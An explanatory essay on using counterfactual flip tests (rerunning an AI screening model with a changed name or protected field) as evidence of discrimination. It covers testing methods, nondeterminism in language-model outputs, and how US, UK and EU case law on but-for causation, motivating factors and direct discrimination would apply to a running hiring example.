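# Counterfactual Flip Tests of AI Decisions as Evidence of Discrimination

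## What a flip test is and what discrimination law asks

A flip test checks an automated decision for discrimination. After an AI system has made a decision about a person, the tester edits the input to change the person's race, sex or other protected characteristic (a trait on which the law forbids discrimination), or a signal of it such as a name, and runs the system again. If the outcome changes, for instance from rejection to acceptance, the decision has flipped. Researchers have run such tests on models that screen job applicants, recommend loans and sort emergency patients by urgency.

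The method comes from experiments on human employers, in which researchers send fictitious applications with matching qualifications and vary only a signal of the applicant's identity. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) note in *Before a Human Reads the Name* that more than 140 such studies in 30 countries found widespread racial and ethnic discrimination in hiring. In one experiment with more than 83,000 applications, distinctively Black names reduced the employer contact rate by 2.1 percentage points.

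Few courts have ruled directly on what a flip proves. The statutes described below are settled law, but lawyers and computer scientists who write about applying them to a flip mostly argue by analogy from cases about human decisions.

### A running example

Suppose an employer uses a model to score job applications and shortlists everyone who scores 60 or more. Three people apply. A tester then resubmits each application, changing only the name so that it signals another race.

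| Applicant | Score under own name | Score under the other name | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 57 | 61 | flips from rejection to shortlist |
| B | 40 | 44 | rejected both times |
| C | 75 | 79 | shortlisted both times |

The other name adds four points to each applicant's score, but only A's decision flips. The flip rate, the share of tested decisions that flip under one stated change, is one in three. If the employer had set the cut-off at 42, B's decision would have flipped and A's would not. A flip therefore depends on how much the name moves the score and how close the applicant's score was to the cut-off.

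Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, tried two ways to identify flips in US census records, with an income above $50,000 standing in for being hired. The first used the share of a person's score that came from protected features. It got 0.265 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, which is worse than guessing. The second used the size of the change in score after the edit, and got 0.963. A candidate far below the hiring cutoff can owe much of their score to protected features and still face no risk of a different outcome.

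### Three ways to make the change

When a model uses tabular data, the tester can edit individual fields. Barach's procedure sets the protected fields, and others that closely track them, to the values of the advantaged group. It leaves the fields for skills and experience unchanged, scores the person again and records a flip if the two scores fall on different sides of the cut-off. This takes two queries per decision and no access to the model's internals. The test can detect only the influence of the fields the tester chose to edit, so it misses the effect of any field that counts as merit but also tracks race.

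A language model's input is text and often has no field for race, so the tester changes a signal of race instead, such as a name. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) uses six versions of each synthetic profile that differ only in first name and surname, chosen to suggest a white, Black or Hispanic man or woman. Keita and colleagues change more at once. Each of their 2,484 résumés has twelve versions, which vary the name and honorific, the pronouns, a clause about affiliations and languages, and adjectives that people associate with men or women.

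In both designs, a signal of group membership may convey more than intended or go unrecognized. A name that suggests race also suggests social class, and Morla and colleagues accept that any disparity they find is a response to everything the name suggests. When Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the group behind a sample of full profiles, the models named the intended group almost every time for Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions. They did so in only 8% of answers for white versions, mostly because they replied that they could not tell. A test that compares "Black" with "white" résumés may therefore compare applicants the model identifies as Black with applicants whose race it cannot identify.

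Field edits and name swaps are usually all-else-equal changes, in which the characteristic or its signal changes and every other input stays fixed. The remaining method rebuilds the whole applicant with a causal model, a set of equations for how race or sex influences schooling, address, work history and so on. The tester uses A's application to infer background facts that the equations leave unexplained, such as her aptitude, then changes her race and recomputes everything that race influences in the causal model. This is a knock-on change. The hiring model then scores the rebuilt A, who might have attended a different school and held a different first job, so her score could be far from 61.

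The computer scientist Matt Kusner and his colleagues define a decision as counterfactually fair if it would be the same in a world where the person's protected characteristic had been different. Morla and colleagues say that their name swap is not a counterfactual in that sense. The causal method can also separate the routes by which a characteristic influences a decision. *PopResume* (2026), a résumé dataset for testing screening models, helps distinguish disparities that arise through job-relevant qualifications from those that arise through other routes. These analyses depend on the causal model's equations, which two experts may write differently.

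So "A's decision flips" is incomplete until the tester says what changed and what stayed fixed. In the running example, the tester swaps only the name unless otherwise stated.

### Why a model can be rerun, and why it may answer differently

No one can run this test on a human manager, because a manager who has read A's application will remember it and cannot return to their earlier state of mind to read it under another name. Experiments on employers instead compare averages over many applications, which shows a pattern but not what would have happened to any one applicant.

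A trained model is a fixed mathematical function, so if the employer has kept the model version, the instructions and the original application, a tester can submit an altered application to the same system that made the decision. The system will have no memory of the original. Morla and colleagues send each version as a separate request for this reason. A side-by-side comparison loses this advantage because the model processes all the versions together. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) gave five current models four copies of one profile under four names, then asked what the request had been for. 89% of the answers described it as a test of fairness or bias, and the models ranked the four copies equal in every case.

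A conventional scoring model gives the same score whenever it is run on the same input, so a single rerun with only the name changed shows what score the applicant would have received under the other name.

Many language models sample their outputs. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains that the model computes a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next and converts the scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token using a pseudo-random number generator. If the model assigns a job application a 60% probability of "reject" and 40% of "shortlist", different runs will produce different answers. Someone who recorded the generator's state and controlled all the other conditions could replay a run exactly, but employers who rent a model over the internet rarely control those conditions.

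Operators can set the "temperature" to zero, which makes the software always take the top-scoring token, but its output often still varies. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this remaining variation mainly to server load. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition affects the result. For example, a computer that adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20 returns 0 instead of 0.1. A server processes requests in batches, and the batch size, which depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment, can alter the order of addition. The resulting differences are tiny, but they change the answer when the top two tokens are nearly tied, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), one small OpenAI model gave different outputs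 to identical prompts at temperature zero about a quarter of the time, and a small Meta model did so less than a tenth of the time. Many of those differences may be in wording that wouldn't affect a hiring decision. But a change of name is also most likely to tip the result when tokens are nearly tied, so the applicants whose results are most likely to flip are often those whose results would vary even if the name stayed the same.

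In a second version of A, a language model decides, and the tester submits the woman's application 100 times under each name. The model rejects her 60 times under her own name and 40 times under the other.

If the tester had run each form only once, the chance of a rejection under her own name and an acceptance under the other would have been 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. The chance of the reverse would have been 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, for a total 52% chance of seeing a flip. But if she had submitted the application twice under her own name, the two outcomes would have differed with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 48%. This is the noise floor, the rate at which outcomes differ when the input stays the same. A single flip is therefore almost no evidence that the name matters. The repeated runs are much stronger evidence, because if the name made no difference, a gap of 20 or more acceptances between two batches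 of 100 would occur by chance less than one time in a hundred.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main American statute on discrimination at work, forbids an employer to refuse to hire a person "because of such individual's race, color, religion, sex, or national origin". Treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic is called disparate treatment in the United States and direct discrimination in the United Kingdom and the European Union. American courts describe disparate treatment as intentional discrimination. Because few employers state their motives, a court may infer intent from the difference in treatment itself.

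A Stanford AI Lab guide for machine-learning researchers sets out the usual order of proof. The applicant first presents enough evidence to support an inference of discrimination. This can be a remark that reveals a discriminatory motive, statistics, or a comparison with someone in a similar position whom the employer treated better. The employer then offers another explanation, and the applicant tries to show that it is a pretext. Statistics alone will not normally prove an individual's case. In the United States, the burden of persuading the court stays with the applicant throughout. In the United Kingdom and the European Union, once the applicant has established facts from which a court could presume discrimination, the employer must prove that it did not discriminate.

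Disparate impact, called indirect discrimination in Britain and the EU, occurs when a practice that is neutral on its face harms a protected group more than others and lacks sufficient justification. Under Title VII, the applicant must first show that a particular employment practice causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by proposing an alternative practice that the employer refuses to adopt. If the elements of a decision process "are not capable of separation for analysis", the applicant may challenge the process as a whole. Congress added that provision in 1991, and extending it to a language model would be a reasonable argument by analogy.

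A flip test bears differently on these two claims. A model that never sees names might shortlist 50 of every 100 white applicants and 30 of every 100 Black applicants. Swapping names would change no decisions, but the ratio of the two rates would be 0.6, below the four-fifths mark that American regulators have long used as a rough sign of disparate impact. A's flip gives no information about group totals. The choice of claim also determines which defences are available, because Title VII bars an employer from using business necessity to defend against a claim of intentional discrimination. If A's rejection is disparate treatment, the employer cannot justify it by showing that the model predicts job performance well.

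Disparate impact faces political opposition in the United States. In June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that the disparate-impact guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, are unconstitutional. Under the opinion, an employer need only show that a practice is reasonable, useful or serves a valid business purpose. The opinion binds federal agencies but is not a court ruling, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026). National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) adds that it does not change Title VII, private lawsuits or state law. The law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson argue that the opinion misdescribes how disparate impact is proved and misreads the statute, according to their abstract in Legal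 Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). The EEOC has since sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its guidelines for review, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports.

Whichever claim A brings, she has to meet the civil standard of proof, which means showing that the disputed fact is more likely than not to be true. American lawyers call this standard the preponderance of the evidence, and British lawyers call it the balance of probabilities. It is far lower than the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt.

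The A who scores 57 and 61 easily meets the standard, because the model would have shortlisted the same application under the other name. The A whose outcomes vary is rejected in 60% of runs under her own name and 40% under the other. The 60% is not the probability that her name caused the one rejection she received, because the model might have rejected her under the other name too.

### The wrong, evidence of the wrong, or neither

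People can agree on all these figures and still disagree about A's claim, because they disagree about whether a flip is itself discrimination, evidence of discrimination, or neither.

Someone who thinks the flip is itself the wrong will say that A lost a place the same application would have won under another name, so the name was a but-for cause, a factor without which the outcome would have been different. Someone who thinks the flip is evidence will treat the renamed A as one comparator, to weigh alongside real applicants and whatever explanation the employer gives. Others may deny that it is either, arguing that changing a name does not change a race, or that discrimination lies in human purposes or in the outcomes of whole groups.

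The model deducted the same four points from B and C as from A, which a comparison of outcomes alone would miss. Title VII also covers decisions in which a protected characteristic was a motivating factor, meaning that it played a part even if the outcome would have been the same without it. B, whom the employer would have rejected under either name, may therefore have a complaint as well.

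## The view that a flip proves discrimination

The strongest legal support for treating A's flip as proof of discrimination comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020). Three employees sued after their employers dismissed them, allegedly for being gay or transgender. Title VII does not mention sexual orientation or transgender status, so the employees had to show that their employers acted "because of" sex. The Court held, by six votes to three, that an employer who dismisses someone for being gay or transgender acts because of sex.

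Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, based the decision on but-for causation, which he said the words "because of" in Title VII incorporate. He explained that the way to find a but-for cause is to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". He imagined an employer with two employees, a man and a woman, who are both attracted to men and are otherwise alike. If the employer dismisses only the man, changing his sex would have saved his job, so his sex was a but-for cause of the dismissal.

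The Court could only imagine making that change, but a tester can make it on a trained model and observe the result. On this view, a flip is a direct observation of but-for causation, so a claimant who has one has the causal proof that Title VII requires.

### *Bostock* applied to applicant A

The employer refused to hire A when it left her off the shortlist. With the other name, she would have scored four points higher and made the shortlist. If the name stands for race, race was a but-for cause of her rejection.

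An event can have several but-for causes, so an employer "cannot avoid liability just by citing some other factor". The Court gives the example of a collision in which one driver ran a red light and the other failed to signal a turn. Each failure can be a but-for cause of the crash. The employer may reply that A scored 57 because she has little experience, but even if two more years of work would also have added four points, her short career would only be another but-for cause of her score.

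Race does not have to be the main cause either. Congress could have written "solely" or "primarily because of" into Title VII, as it did in other statutes, but it chose not to. The name accounts for only four points of A's score, yet those four points kept her off the shortlist.

The employer also could not defend itself by showing that the model shortlists Black and white applicants at the same rate. The Court relied here on *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), in which an employer made women pay more into a pension fund because women live longer on average. The employer could present the rule as even-handed between the sexes as groups, but any individual woman might die as early as a man, and she paid more because of her sex. Gorsuch added that an employer who fires Hannah for not being feminine enough and Bob for not being masculine enough has broken the law twice.

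The parties in *Bostock* also disputed what counts as changing "one thing", which matters for every flip test. The employers argued that imagining Gerald Bostock as a woman attracted to men changes both his sex and his sexual orientation. They wanted to compare him with a woman attracted to women, whom they would have dismissed too. The Court answered with the example of an employer who hires only men as mechanics and only women as secretaries. If he rejects a woman who applies to be a mechanic, the Court reasoned, nobody would compare her with a man who applies to be a secretary just to hold constant the trait of defying gender roles.

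That answer works because neither sexual orientation nor defying gender roles can be described without reference to sex. It does not solve the problem that a name suggests social class as well as race. If the model took four points off A for the class her name suggests, a name that signalled another race but the same class might have left her at 57. The tester would need evidence to answer this objection, for instance from trying several names that differ in race but not in class. Some critics go further and deny that "the same applicant, but of another race" has a definite meaning.

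The largest gap in the argument concerns intent. *Bostock* first states that an employer violates Title VII when it "intentionally" dismisses someone based in part on sex, and then that a violation has occurred if "changing the employee's sex would have yielded a different choice". The two versions of the rule gave the same result for the employers in *Bostock*, because an employer who adopts a policy against gay employees means to apply it. They may give different results for A, since perhaps nobody at the company knew that names affected the score.

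A's lawyers could cite another of the Court's examples, an application form with a single box for anyone who is either Black or Catholic. An employer who rejects everyone who ticks the box breaks the law even if he never learns which applicants are Black, so ignorance about individual applicants is no defence. But the employer in the example wrote the rule himself, whereas A's employer bought or trained a model that had learned one. The Court in *Bostock* did not have to decide whether using such a model amounts to intentional reliance on race.

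### Claims that require but-for cause

A Title VII claimant challenging a hiring decision can also rely on the motivating-factor test, which is easier to meet. Three other kinds of claim require but-for cause: age discrimination, under *Gross v. FBL Financial Services* (2009); retaliation under Title VII, under *University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center v. Nassar* (2013); and race discrimination in contracting, under *Comcast v. National Association of African American-Owned Media* (2020). When a human made the decision, the claimant has to argue about what that person would otherwise have done. A flip would be direct evidence of what a model would otherwise have done, but none of the three cases involved a model, so the argument is by analogy.

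The details a tester must change depend on the discrimination claim. Suppose a model rejects a 58-year-old who has worked for 33 years. If the tester changes only her date of birth to make her 35, the application describes someone who started work at age two, and the model may respond to the contradiction. Also deleting 23 years of work removes experience that the employer may lawfully value. Cutting the work history in both versions to the last ten years avoids the contradiction, but then neither version is the application the model rejected.

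Retaliation means punishing someone for opposing discrimination, for example by filing a complaint. Having complained is not a protected characteristic, but the same method works. If a model ranks staff for promotion by reading their personnel files, the tester deletes the record of the complaint and runs the model again. This test is cleaner than changing race or age, because a complaint is a single event that the same employee could easily not have made. The tester must still remove other traces of the complaint, such as a manager's note about "conflict" in the month after it.

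The contracting claim arises under section 1981, an 1866 statute that gives everyone the same right to make contracts as white citizens. It covers loans and services as well as jobs. A loan applicant would rely on a name swap much like A's and would face the same dispute about what else the name conveys.

### Differential treatment without intent

In *The But-For Theory of Anti-Discrimination Law*, the law professor Katie Eyer (2021) offers a way to address the problem of intent. She argues that the early disparate treatment cases date from a time when judges believed that treating people differently was the same as intending to do so. But a manager can treat people differently without intending to. He may deny a mother a promotion because he assumes she is less committed to work, without ever consciously considering her sex. If he would not have assumed the same of a father, he has treated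 her differently because of her sex.

Eyer thinks the law should cover every such case. She would make but-for cause the central question, and a judge or jury would decide it as a question of fact from all the relevant evidence. Claimants could prove but-for cause by showing conscious intent, but they would not have to show intent or identify a biased individual.

Eyer's theory suits automated decisions. In A's case, an engineer may have chosen the training data, a vendor may have trained the model and a personnel manager may have set the cut-off at 60, all without intending anything about race. A court that followed Eyer would consider the rerun without first looking for a culprit, whom it might never find. The choice of theory could also decide whether A gets a trial. Eyer reports that courts end most discrimination cases before trial, often under technical rules that don't address whether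 discrimination took place. Early dismissals make up 86% of litigated outcomes. A flip would give A a concrete fact to use against dismissal under those rules.

Eyer's theory is a proposal, although she bases it on decided cases. She reads *Gross*, *Nassar*, *Comcast* and *Bostock* as a series in which the Supreme Court drew the but-for principle from the plain words of the statutes, and this reading should appeal to judges who put the text first. But *Bostock* also repeats the older rule that a difference in treatment must be intentional. To adopt Eyer's view in A's case, a court would have to explain why that rule does not limit the but-for principle.

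Eyer also expects resistance from lawyers who favour claimants. Many of them regard the but-for test as a poor substitute for the motivating-factor test and for disparate impact. She once agreed, and in 2013 she joined a brief in *Nassar* that argued against the but-for standard. She now thinks much of the opposition rests on the mistaken belief that a but-for cause has to be the only cause.

### Questions that no one can put to a manager

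Eyer concedes that the factual question is often hard to answer. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) argues that it becomes easier when an algorithm makes the decision. Managers may lie about their reasons or not know them, but an investigator with access to an algorithm can rerun its decisions.

They illustrate this with an imaginary trial. A real estate company has hired fewer women than men. The claimant has more schooling than the men it hired, but the company says it cares more about work experience, and the men have more of that. Her lawyers say the company made up this reason afterwards. The managers admit nothing, overheard remarks are inconclusive, and the court cannot tell who is right.

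If the company had used an algorithm, experts could compare how the algorithm treats otherwise similar men and women. In the example, they find no difference, which clears the company of disparate treatment. They then examine the algorithm's design and find that the company trained it to predict an employee's first-year sales, a goal that disadvantages women. Predicting sales over two years would not disadvantage women and would cost the company little, so the company's design choice supports a claim of disparate impact.

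Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish between the "screener", which scores applicants, and the "trainer", which uses past data to produce the screener. A flip test examines only the screener. It can establish that A's name lowered her score by four points, but not whether the cause was the training data, the goal the employer chose or the information the model received. The view that a flip proves discrimination doesn't depend on knowing this, because the name is a but-for cause of the lower score whatever led the screener to use it. The trainer's records may matter more than the flip to a court that wants to know whether anyone acted intentionally.

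Their optimism also depends on legal safeguards. They want the law to require companies to store every component of an algorithm, including the training data, and to make it available for experiments. They warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now. For example, if A's employer has replaced the model and deleted the old version, she cannot show what the old version would have done.

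One of their own examples is a difficult case for the view that every flip is discrimination. Suppose teachers write weaker recommendation letters for students of one race because of prejudice. An algorithm that knows each applicant's race can learn that these students do better at college than their letters suggest, and can raise its predictions for them. Changing such an applicant's race lowers the prediction, so some decisions will flip. A supporter of the strict view has to call this discrimination, even though the algorithm uses race to undo the effect of prejudice. American law is now closer to the strict view, at least in college admissions, where the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious selection in 2023.

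A flip also does not show whether A would have done better without the model. *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua, 2022) proposes examining this in a second, separate audit. The first audit estimates how much a protected characteristic changes the chance of an outcome, and the second compares that effect in past human decisions with the effect in the algorithm's predictions. If signalling another race changed an applicant's chance of a shortlist place by 12 percentage points under human recruiters and by 8 points under the model, the model reduced the effect by 4 points. A regulator may care about that improvement, but it would be a poor answer to A, because under *Manhart* and *Bostock* an employer cannot excuse its treatment of one person by pointing to its treatment of everyone else.

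### Direct discrimination in the United Kingdom and the European Union

The UK House of Lords set intent aside in *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), thirty years before *Bostock*. The council gave free swimming to people who had reached the state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. Mr and Mrs James were both 61, so she swam free and he had to pay. The Court of Appeal considered the council's subjective reason and found no direct discrimination. A majority of the House of Lords disagreed, asking instead whether Mr James would have received the same treatment but for his sex. Brightmine's *Sex discrimination* (1990) summarizes the decision as holding that the council's intention, motive, reason and purpose were all irrelevant.

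The council's rule was simple enough to test by hand. If a 61-year-old's sex is changed from male to female, the price falls to zero. If a hiring model has a field for sex and A's decision flips when a tester changes only that field, *James* gives her a stronger argument than any American case, because a British employer could not defend itself by saying it did not know how the model worked.

Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth develop this argument in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2022). Most lawyers had treated biased algorithms as indirect discrimination, which an employer can justify. The three authors argue that this focus is legally mistaken and undesirable, because some forms of algorithmic bias may be direct discrimination. The classification matters in practice because the law allows very few justifications for direct discrimination. In *Test-Achats*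 (2011), for example, the EU's Court of Justice ruled against using sex to set insurance premiums, even though sex helps to predict claims.

A claimant can establish direct discrimination by two routes, and A's name swap fits neither perfectly. The first applies when the decision-maker uses a criterion inextricably linked to a protected characteristic, as pregnancy is to sex. British courts require an "exact correspondence", meaning everyone the criterion disadvantages must have the characteristic. The pension age passed this test because only men had to pay at 61. A's name would probably fail it because some white people share it, and the model would take four points off them too.

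According to Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024), the Court of Justice takes a looser approach. It accepted that a ban on large, conspicuous signs of political, philosophical or religious belief could discriminate directly on grounds of religion, even though some people wear such signs for political reasons. But it has held that a person's country of birth does not establish their ethnic origin. Neither ruling settles how the court would treat a name.

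The second route applies when a protected characteristic influences the decision-maker's thinking, consciously or not. Kelly-Lyth (2023) notes in *Algorithmic discrimination at work* that a worker whose manager is implicitly biased already has a claim of direct discrimination in Britain. By analogy, a model that lowers A's score because her name suggests her race is doing what that manager does. But Weerts and colleagues point out that judges have decided these cases intuitively and have left no clear test for applying the law to a machine.

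British and EU courts also don't treat the but-for question as decisive on its own. In the British case *B v A*, a manager dismissed a woman after their romantic relationship ended. She argued that she would have kept her job if she had been a man, because there would have been no relationship. She lost because the breakdown was the reason for the dismissal and her sex was only part of the background. According to Weerts and colleagues, the protected characteristic must have had a significant influence on the outcome, but it need not be the main cause.

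An all-else-equal flip test is less exposed to this objection than the woman's argument was. Her argument changed her sex from the start, so the relationship disappeared too. A tester who swaps the name on A's application changes only what the model receives and leaves her history as it was. If the outcome still changes, the name influenced the decision. A knock-on change also rewrites A's schooling and earlier jobs, so a different outcome could be due to those instead. The all-else-equal test is therefore better evidence of direct discrimination, even if the causal method shows more fully how race has affected A's life.

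### When a human makes the final decision

Suppose the employer gives A's score to a recruiter, who reads her application and rejects her. The flip still shows that the name moved her score across the cutoff, but not that the recruiter would have shortlisted her at 61. No one can rerun the recruiter's decision with that score to find out.

American courts apply the "cat's paw" rule when bias enters at one stage of a decision and someone else decides at the next. The name comes from a fable in which a monkey persuades a cat to pull chestnuts out of a fire. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011). Vincent Staub, a hospital employee and military reservist, presented evidence that two supervisors resented his military duties and set out to have him dismissed. He accepted that the manager who dismissed him had no such hostility.

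A jury found for Staub, but an appeal court overturned the verdict, reasoning that the supervisors had not been the "singular influence" on the manager, who had looked into the facts herself, as Stoel Rives' *"Cat's Paw" Bias Liability Theory Shows Claws in Supreme Court Ruling* recounts. The Supreme Court reversed that decision by eight votes to none. An employer is liable if a supervisor acts out of bias, intends the act to lead to a dismissal or other penalty, and is thereby a "proximate cause" of it, meaning a cause close enough to the result for the law to assign responsibility. The final decision-maker's use of her own judgment does not by itself remove that liability. The employer is not liable if her investigation leads to the same result for reasons unrelated to the biased act.

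*Staub* concerned a statute that protects members of the armed forces, but SCOTUSblog's *Opinion recap* notes that the statute's wording on motivating factors is very similar to Title VII's. To use the rule, A would put the model in the supervisors' place and the recruiter in the manager's. The first two elements would then be hard to satisfy, because a model has no hostility and does not intend her rejection. A would have to find a biased person behind the model, or persuade the court to treat the score as the employer's own criterion, like the box on the application form in *Bostock*, rather than a subordinate's act.

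Either way, she must show that the score affected the recruiter's decision. The best evidence would be the recruiter's record with other applicants. Suppose the recruiter saw which applicants had reached 60, and shortlisted 90% of those just above that mark and 5% of those just below it. Applicants just above and just below 60 have similar merits, so the gap comes mainly from the score. If a higher score never leads the recruiter to reject someone they would otherwise have shortlisted, then of every 100 applicants just below 60, the recruiter rejects 95 but would have shortlisted 85 of those 95 had they scored just above it. For a typical applicant in A's position, the chance that a score of 61 would have put her on the shortlist is therefore 85/95, or about 89%.

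If the recruiter had shortlisted only 40% of applicants above the line and 10% of those below it, the same calculation would give 30/90, or 33%. On that evidence alone, A could not show that the score was more likely than not a but-for cause of her rejection. She might still argue under Title VII that the score was a motivating factor, but an older applicant suing over age could not make that argument.

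The employer controls most of this evidence. Kleinberg and colleagues observe that, under proper regulation, an investigator could see exactly where humans overrode an algorithm. A would also want to know whether the recruiter saw the score before reading her application, spent much time on it, and wrote down any reasons at the time. If the recruiter never opens applications that score below 60, there is no second decision to examine, and A is in the same position as if the cut-off alone had rejected her.

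## The view that any influence on the decision is enough

Applicant B's score rose only from 40 to 44 when the tester changed his name, so race lowered his score but was not a but-for cause of his rejection. On a second view, an employer breaks the law whenever race plays any part in a decision. This has been the rule under Title VII since 1991 for race, color, religion, sex and national origin, but a claimant like B wins very little under it.

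### Good reasons mixed with bad ones

The doctrine began with the U.S. Supreme Court's *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989). Ann Hopkins was the only woman among 88 candidates for partnership at an accounting firm in 1982, and the firm put her candidacy on hold. She had played a key role in winning a large government contract, but colleagues found her harsh with staff, and the trial judge accepted that the firm had not invented this complaint. Some partners also disliked her manner because she was a woman. One called her "macho", another advised "a course at charm school", and the partner who explained the decision told her to dress more femininely and wear make-up.

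Nobody could say what the partners would have done with an equally harsh man. Justice William Brennan, writing for four of the nine justices, thought Hopkins should not have to prove what they would have done. He imagined two forces pushing an object, each strong enough to move it alone. If one force had been absent, the object would still have moved, so neither is a but-for cause, and a strict but-for test implies, wrongly in Brennan's view, that nothing caused the motion. He thought courts should ask whether sex was a factor in the decision at the moment the firm made it.

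But Title VII also leaves employers free to reject people for other reasons, so the Court divided the burden of proof. The claimant had to prove that sex played a motivating part. The employer could then escape liability by proving that it would more likely than not have made the same decision anyway. Brennan added that the employer could not meet this burden just by giving a reason that would have justified the decision. A firm that promotes harsh men might be able to justify turning down a harsh woman, but her harshness alone would not have led it to do so.

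Justice Sandra Day O'Connor agreed with the result on narrower grounds. She read "because of" to mean but-for cause and would have shifted the burden only when the claimant had direct evidence that sex was a "substantial factor". Many lower courts followed her.

### What Congress changed in 1991

Two years later Congress amended Title VII so that a claimant establishes a violation by showing that a protected characteristic was "a motivating factor for any employment practice", even if other factors motivated it too. Proof that the employer would have made the same decision without that factor no longer defeats the claim. This same-decision defence now only limits the remedy. If it succeeds, the court may still declare that the employer broke the law, order it to change its practice and make it pay some of the claimant's legal fees, but may not award damages or back pay, or order the employer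 to hire, reinstate or promote the claimant.

The amendment left open whether claimants still needed the direct evidence O'Connor had required. In *Desert Palace, Inc. v. Costa* (2003), a Las Vegas casino had dismissed its only female warehouse worker after a fight with a male colleague, whom it only suspended. The U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that she could prove a motivating factor with circumstantial evidence, because Congress had not required any special kind of proof. By analogy, B could offer a rerun that shows a change in score without direct evidence such as a hostile email from whoever chose the model.

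Some state laws are broader than the federal ones. The Texas Labor Code, for example, also applies the motivating-factor rule to age and disability, with the same limit on remedies.

### The employer's own rerun

B's evidence is that his name accounts for four of the 20 points by which he missed the shortlist. The employer can answer with the same test by rerunning his application under the other name, getting a score of 44, and showing that it would still have rejected him. In *Price Waterhouse*, Brennan expected employers to bring some objective evidence of what they would have decided, while Justice Byron White thought credible testimony could be enough. A rerun is more objective than anything the accounting firm could have offered about its partners. So if B wins, he can expect a declaration, perhaps an order to hide names from the model, and reimbursement of some legal fees. The order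 would help later applicants in A's position more than it would help B.

A can use the motivating-factor rule too, and the employer's defence fails against her because the rerun gives 61. The rule helps her most when the evidence is incomplete. Suppose the employer has deleted the model, but an old audit shows that names like hers lowered applicants' scores by one to six points. Her score under the other name could have been anywhere from 58 to 63. That doubt counts against A in a but-for claim, but under the motivating-factor rule she can use the audit to show that her name had some influence. The employer then has to prove that it would have made the same decision anyway, so the doubt counts against the employer.

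A can still lose her damages after the burden of proof shifts to the employer. If a recruiter made the final decision and there was only a 33% chance that a higher score would have put A on the shortlist, there was a 67% chance that she would have been rejected anyway, so the employer proves its defence.

C lost four points and still made the shortlist, so the employer has made no decision against C. O'Connor quoted a senator who told Congress in 1964 that the law required "some specific external act, more than a mental act". A score that nobody uses again is closer to a mental act. But if the employer later makes a single offer to the top scorer, and a rival has 77, C is in the same position as A, losing the job with 75 when 79 would have won it.

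B and C might also point to a provision of the U.S. Code that forbids employers to "adjust the scores of" employment-related tests, or otherwise alter the results, on the basis of race or sex. The provision doesn't mention a changed outcome. But Congress was aiming at employers who graded test-takers against others of their own race. It isn't clear that a model that produces a lower score in the first place has adjusted or altered one, so applying the provision to a hiring model would rest on an uncertain analogy.

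### When two causes are each enough

Suppose the model also takes four points off for a woman's name. A fourth applicant, D, is a Black woman, and the tester runs her application under four names.

| | Woman's name | Man's name |
|---|---|---|
| **Name suggests a Black applicant** | 53, rejected (D's own name) | 57, rejected |
| **Name suggests a white applicant** | 57, rejected | 61, shortlisted |

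Changing only D's race or only her sex leaves her rejected, but changing both puts her on the shortlist. Her race and sex are like Brennan's two forces, since either deduction is enough to keep a 61-point application off the list. A tester who follows the instruction in *Bostock* to change one thing at a time will record no flips for D and find that neither her race nor her sex was a but-for cause.

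Each single change still moves the scores in this table by four points, which would alert a careful tester. Another model might subtract eight points, once, for any name that does not suggest a white man. D would then score 53 under her own name and under either single change, and 61 only when the tester changed both. The tester would see no difference in the outcome or the score until they tried the combination.

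The employer might try the same-decision defence against each half of D's claim. It would argue that it would have rejected her for her sex even if it had ignored her race, and for her race even if it had ignored her sex. This defence should fail under the reasoning in *Price Waterhouse*, where Brennan required a legitimate reason that, "standing alone", would have led to the same decision. D scores 61 once the tester removes both unlawful reasons. A but-for claim under section 1981 would be harder for her because that statute does not cover sex. The employer could therefore try to defeat her race claim by proving that it discriminated against women.

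### Bavli's factorial standard

Bavli (2020), in *Cause and Effect in Antidiscrimination Law*, compares such cases to a classic problem in accident law, in which two fires merge and burn down a lodge that either would have destroyed alone. Under the but-for test, neither fire caused the loss, which almost everyone finds absurd. But Bavli thinks the motivating-factor test is hardly a test at all. He imagines an employer who dwells on an antisemitic stereotype throughout the hiring process and then rejects a Jewish applicant for a driving job because he has no driving licence. If the stereotype need not have made any difference to the decision, jurors have only their intuition to tell them whether it motivated the rejection.

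He proposes a "factorial" standard, named after experiments that vary several factors at once. The court sets out the outcome for every combination of factors and checks whether changing the protected characteristic changes the outcome in any of them. In D's table, race makes no difference among the women's names but does among the men's, so race is a cause of her rejection, and sex is too by the same reasoning. One way to measure the effect is to average across the table. The model shortlists one of the two applications with white names and neither of those with Black names, so the effect of race is (0 + 1)/2 − (0 + 0)/2 = 0.5.

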